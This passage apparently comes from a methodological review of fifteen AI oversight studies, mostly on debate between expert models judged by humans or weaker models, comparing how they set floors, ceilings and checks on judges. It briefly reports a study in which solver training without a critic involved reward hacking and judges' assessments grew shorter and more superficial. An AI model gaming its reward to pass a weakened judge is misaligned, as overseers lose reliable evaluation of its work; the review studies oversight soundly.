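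Few studies test their judges directly, and the indirect evidence varies a lot in quality. Kenton and colleagues report how often a judge failed to give a valid answer, which detects only a complete breakdown. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the solver trained without a critic, and they became more superficial, roughly as a bored human judge's would. Arcadia Alignment can't check for similar changes because its judges answer with a single token, with no reasoning to read.

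*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), which is not in the table, has the most careful procedure for human judges. Participants read a debate about the identity of the culprit in a story. Before the main debate, they had to pass a check on the instructions and complete a practice round with feedback. Each turn stayed on screen for a minimum time, and participants couldn't give a verdict until they had marked every turn as read. Questions about bias came after the verdict, so they couldn't prompt anyone to look for it.

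The researchers excluded 31 of 400 judges for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. The story question came after the debate, so the exclusions could in principle have distorted a comparison between versions of the debate. But they removed fewer than 8% of the judges, so they can't have moved overall accuracy by more than about 8 points.

### Two codings that could have gone the other way

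Jiang and colleagues tested an unaided judge on the same questions as the debate, and that judge's accuracy could serve as the floor. But the unaided judge chose among all the options, while the debate judge in effect chose between only two, so random guessing between two options is another possible floor. The choice of floor changes the result in most of their twelve combinations of experts, judge and question set.

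| Floor | Debate above it | Equal | Debate below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judge, all options (11–26%) | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between the two experts' answers (50%) | 4 | 1 | 7 |

Debate helps in every case by one standard, but by the other it does harm in most cases. On questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard expert-level test, judges' accuracy with debate was below 50% in all four combinations and below 35% in two of them, so the judges picked the wrong expert more often than the right one. The paper's own theory uses the second standard, 50% accuracy, because it assumes that a judge with no ability picks the right expert half the time.

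The right floor for this study would be an unaided judge choosing between the two experts' answers without seeing any arguments. That judge might do better than chance by recognising a bad answer, or worse if the wrong answers are tempting. Neither available floor is the right one, so the study gets a "partly". The paper's main comparison, between debate and its collaborative alternative, doesn't depend on the floor. The alternative did better than debate in 10 of the 12 combinations, and in 11 of 12 when the team rebalanced the questions so that each expert was initially right about half the time.

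The ceiling in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is harder to classify. It is the 77.3% accuracy of a solver trained with an answer checker. The argument for counting it is that the checker gives the same verdicts as a judge with all the correct answers would. The study is about the solver that training produces, so the solver's accuracy under perfect judging is the natural upper limit.

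However, the 77.3% measures the solver, whereas a ceiling for testing whether a judge can use help should show how accurate that judge could become with good evidence. The figure also depends on the number of training questions. The solver trained with the checker did much better on its training questions than on new ones, and its accuracy on new questions fell when the team cut the training questions to a fifth. With more questions, perfect judging might have produced a better solver.

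The mark is "partly" for these reasons, but a coder who cared only about the training question could reasonably mark it "yes", which would raise the number of full ceilings from one to two.

### Null, positive and mixed results

One might expect studies with null results to include more checks, because their authors have more to explain. The count doesn't show this.

| Result | Studies | Yes | Partly | None found | Share of applicable marks that are "yes" |
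|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 24% |
| Positive | 5 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 21% |
| Mixed | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 24% |

The only visible difference is in the ceilings. Three of the five positive studies have at least a partial ceiling, compared with two of the seven mixed ones and none of the three null ones. Teams that find a gain have a reason to measure the ceiling that other teams lack, since reporting the share of the gap recovered can make a modest improvement look better. But the difference could easily be chance. If ceilings had nothing to do with results, all three partial or full ceilings among the eight positive and null studies would be in positive studies 18% of the time.

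Sorting whole studies also hides where most of the nulls are. Seven of the fifteen are mixed, and the null result in a mixed study doesn't always have the same checks as the positive result. Michael and colleagues used the same stories and the same pool of judges for debates between people and between copies of GPT-4, so most of their checks cover both. By contrast, Carro and colleagues checked whether human participants were paying attention and, separately, how well model judges took on beliefs the researchers had assigned them.

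Published studies probably overstate how often setups pass these checks, because some projects end when a check fails. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks, found that most were too easy for current models or had unreliable labels, and picked the hardest suitable ones they could find. A team that found none might have dropped the project. We also can't tell from published studies how many null results went unpublished because someone noticed a problem with the setup early.

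Advice in the field has so far focused on choosing a fair comparison. Recchia and colleagues suggest that future studies compare their protocols with open consultancy and test whether more time or computing power helps judges whose first impression was wrong. These changes would improve the baselines but wouldn't show whether the experiment could have detected a benefit. Elasky and colleagues come closer by proposing an audit to run before deploying a debate system. The audit would test whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge will verify the critic's claims, which correspond to two of the six columns here.

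### The comparison with psychology

Psychologists have counted the checks in their own studies more systematically. Chester and Lasko (2021), in *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, coded 348 manipulations from 2017. About two fifths relied on face validity alone, meaning the only reason to think they worked was that they looked as if they should.

The closest equivalent in oversight is an unmeasured expert advantage. If hiding a story from the judge counts as good evidence that the experts know more, 2 of the 15 studies (13%) assumed the advantage without good evidence. If it doesn't count, the figure is 9 of 15 (60%), because seven more studies relied on giving the experts evidence or time, or scored experts and judge in ways that don't match. Psychology's figure of two fifths falls between these, so the count doesn't show which field checks more.

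Hiding a story from the judge deserves more credit than most manipulations that rest on face validity, because a judge that isn't shown the story can't know its plot unless it remembers the text from elsewhere. Using a weaker model as the judge is less certain to create a knowledge gap, just as showing someone a sad film may not make them sad, because the weaker model sometimes knows as much as the experts about a question.

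The counts also use different units. Chester and Lasko counted manipulations, and one psychology paper can contain several. Here each study gets one mark per column, based on its best-covered experiment, which makes the oversight studies look better than a count of every manipulation would. Half of the columns (the floor, the ceiling and the known-helpful aid) also aren't manipulation checks. They test whether the outcome could change, which a psychologist might never ask about a rating scale because few people start at the top of it.

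The fifteen studies were also hand-picked, mostly from work on debate, and several research teams appear more than once. Shares calculated from them aren't a reliable guide to the rest of oversight research.
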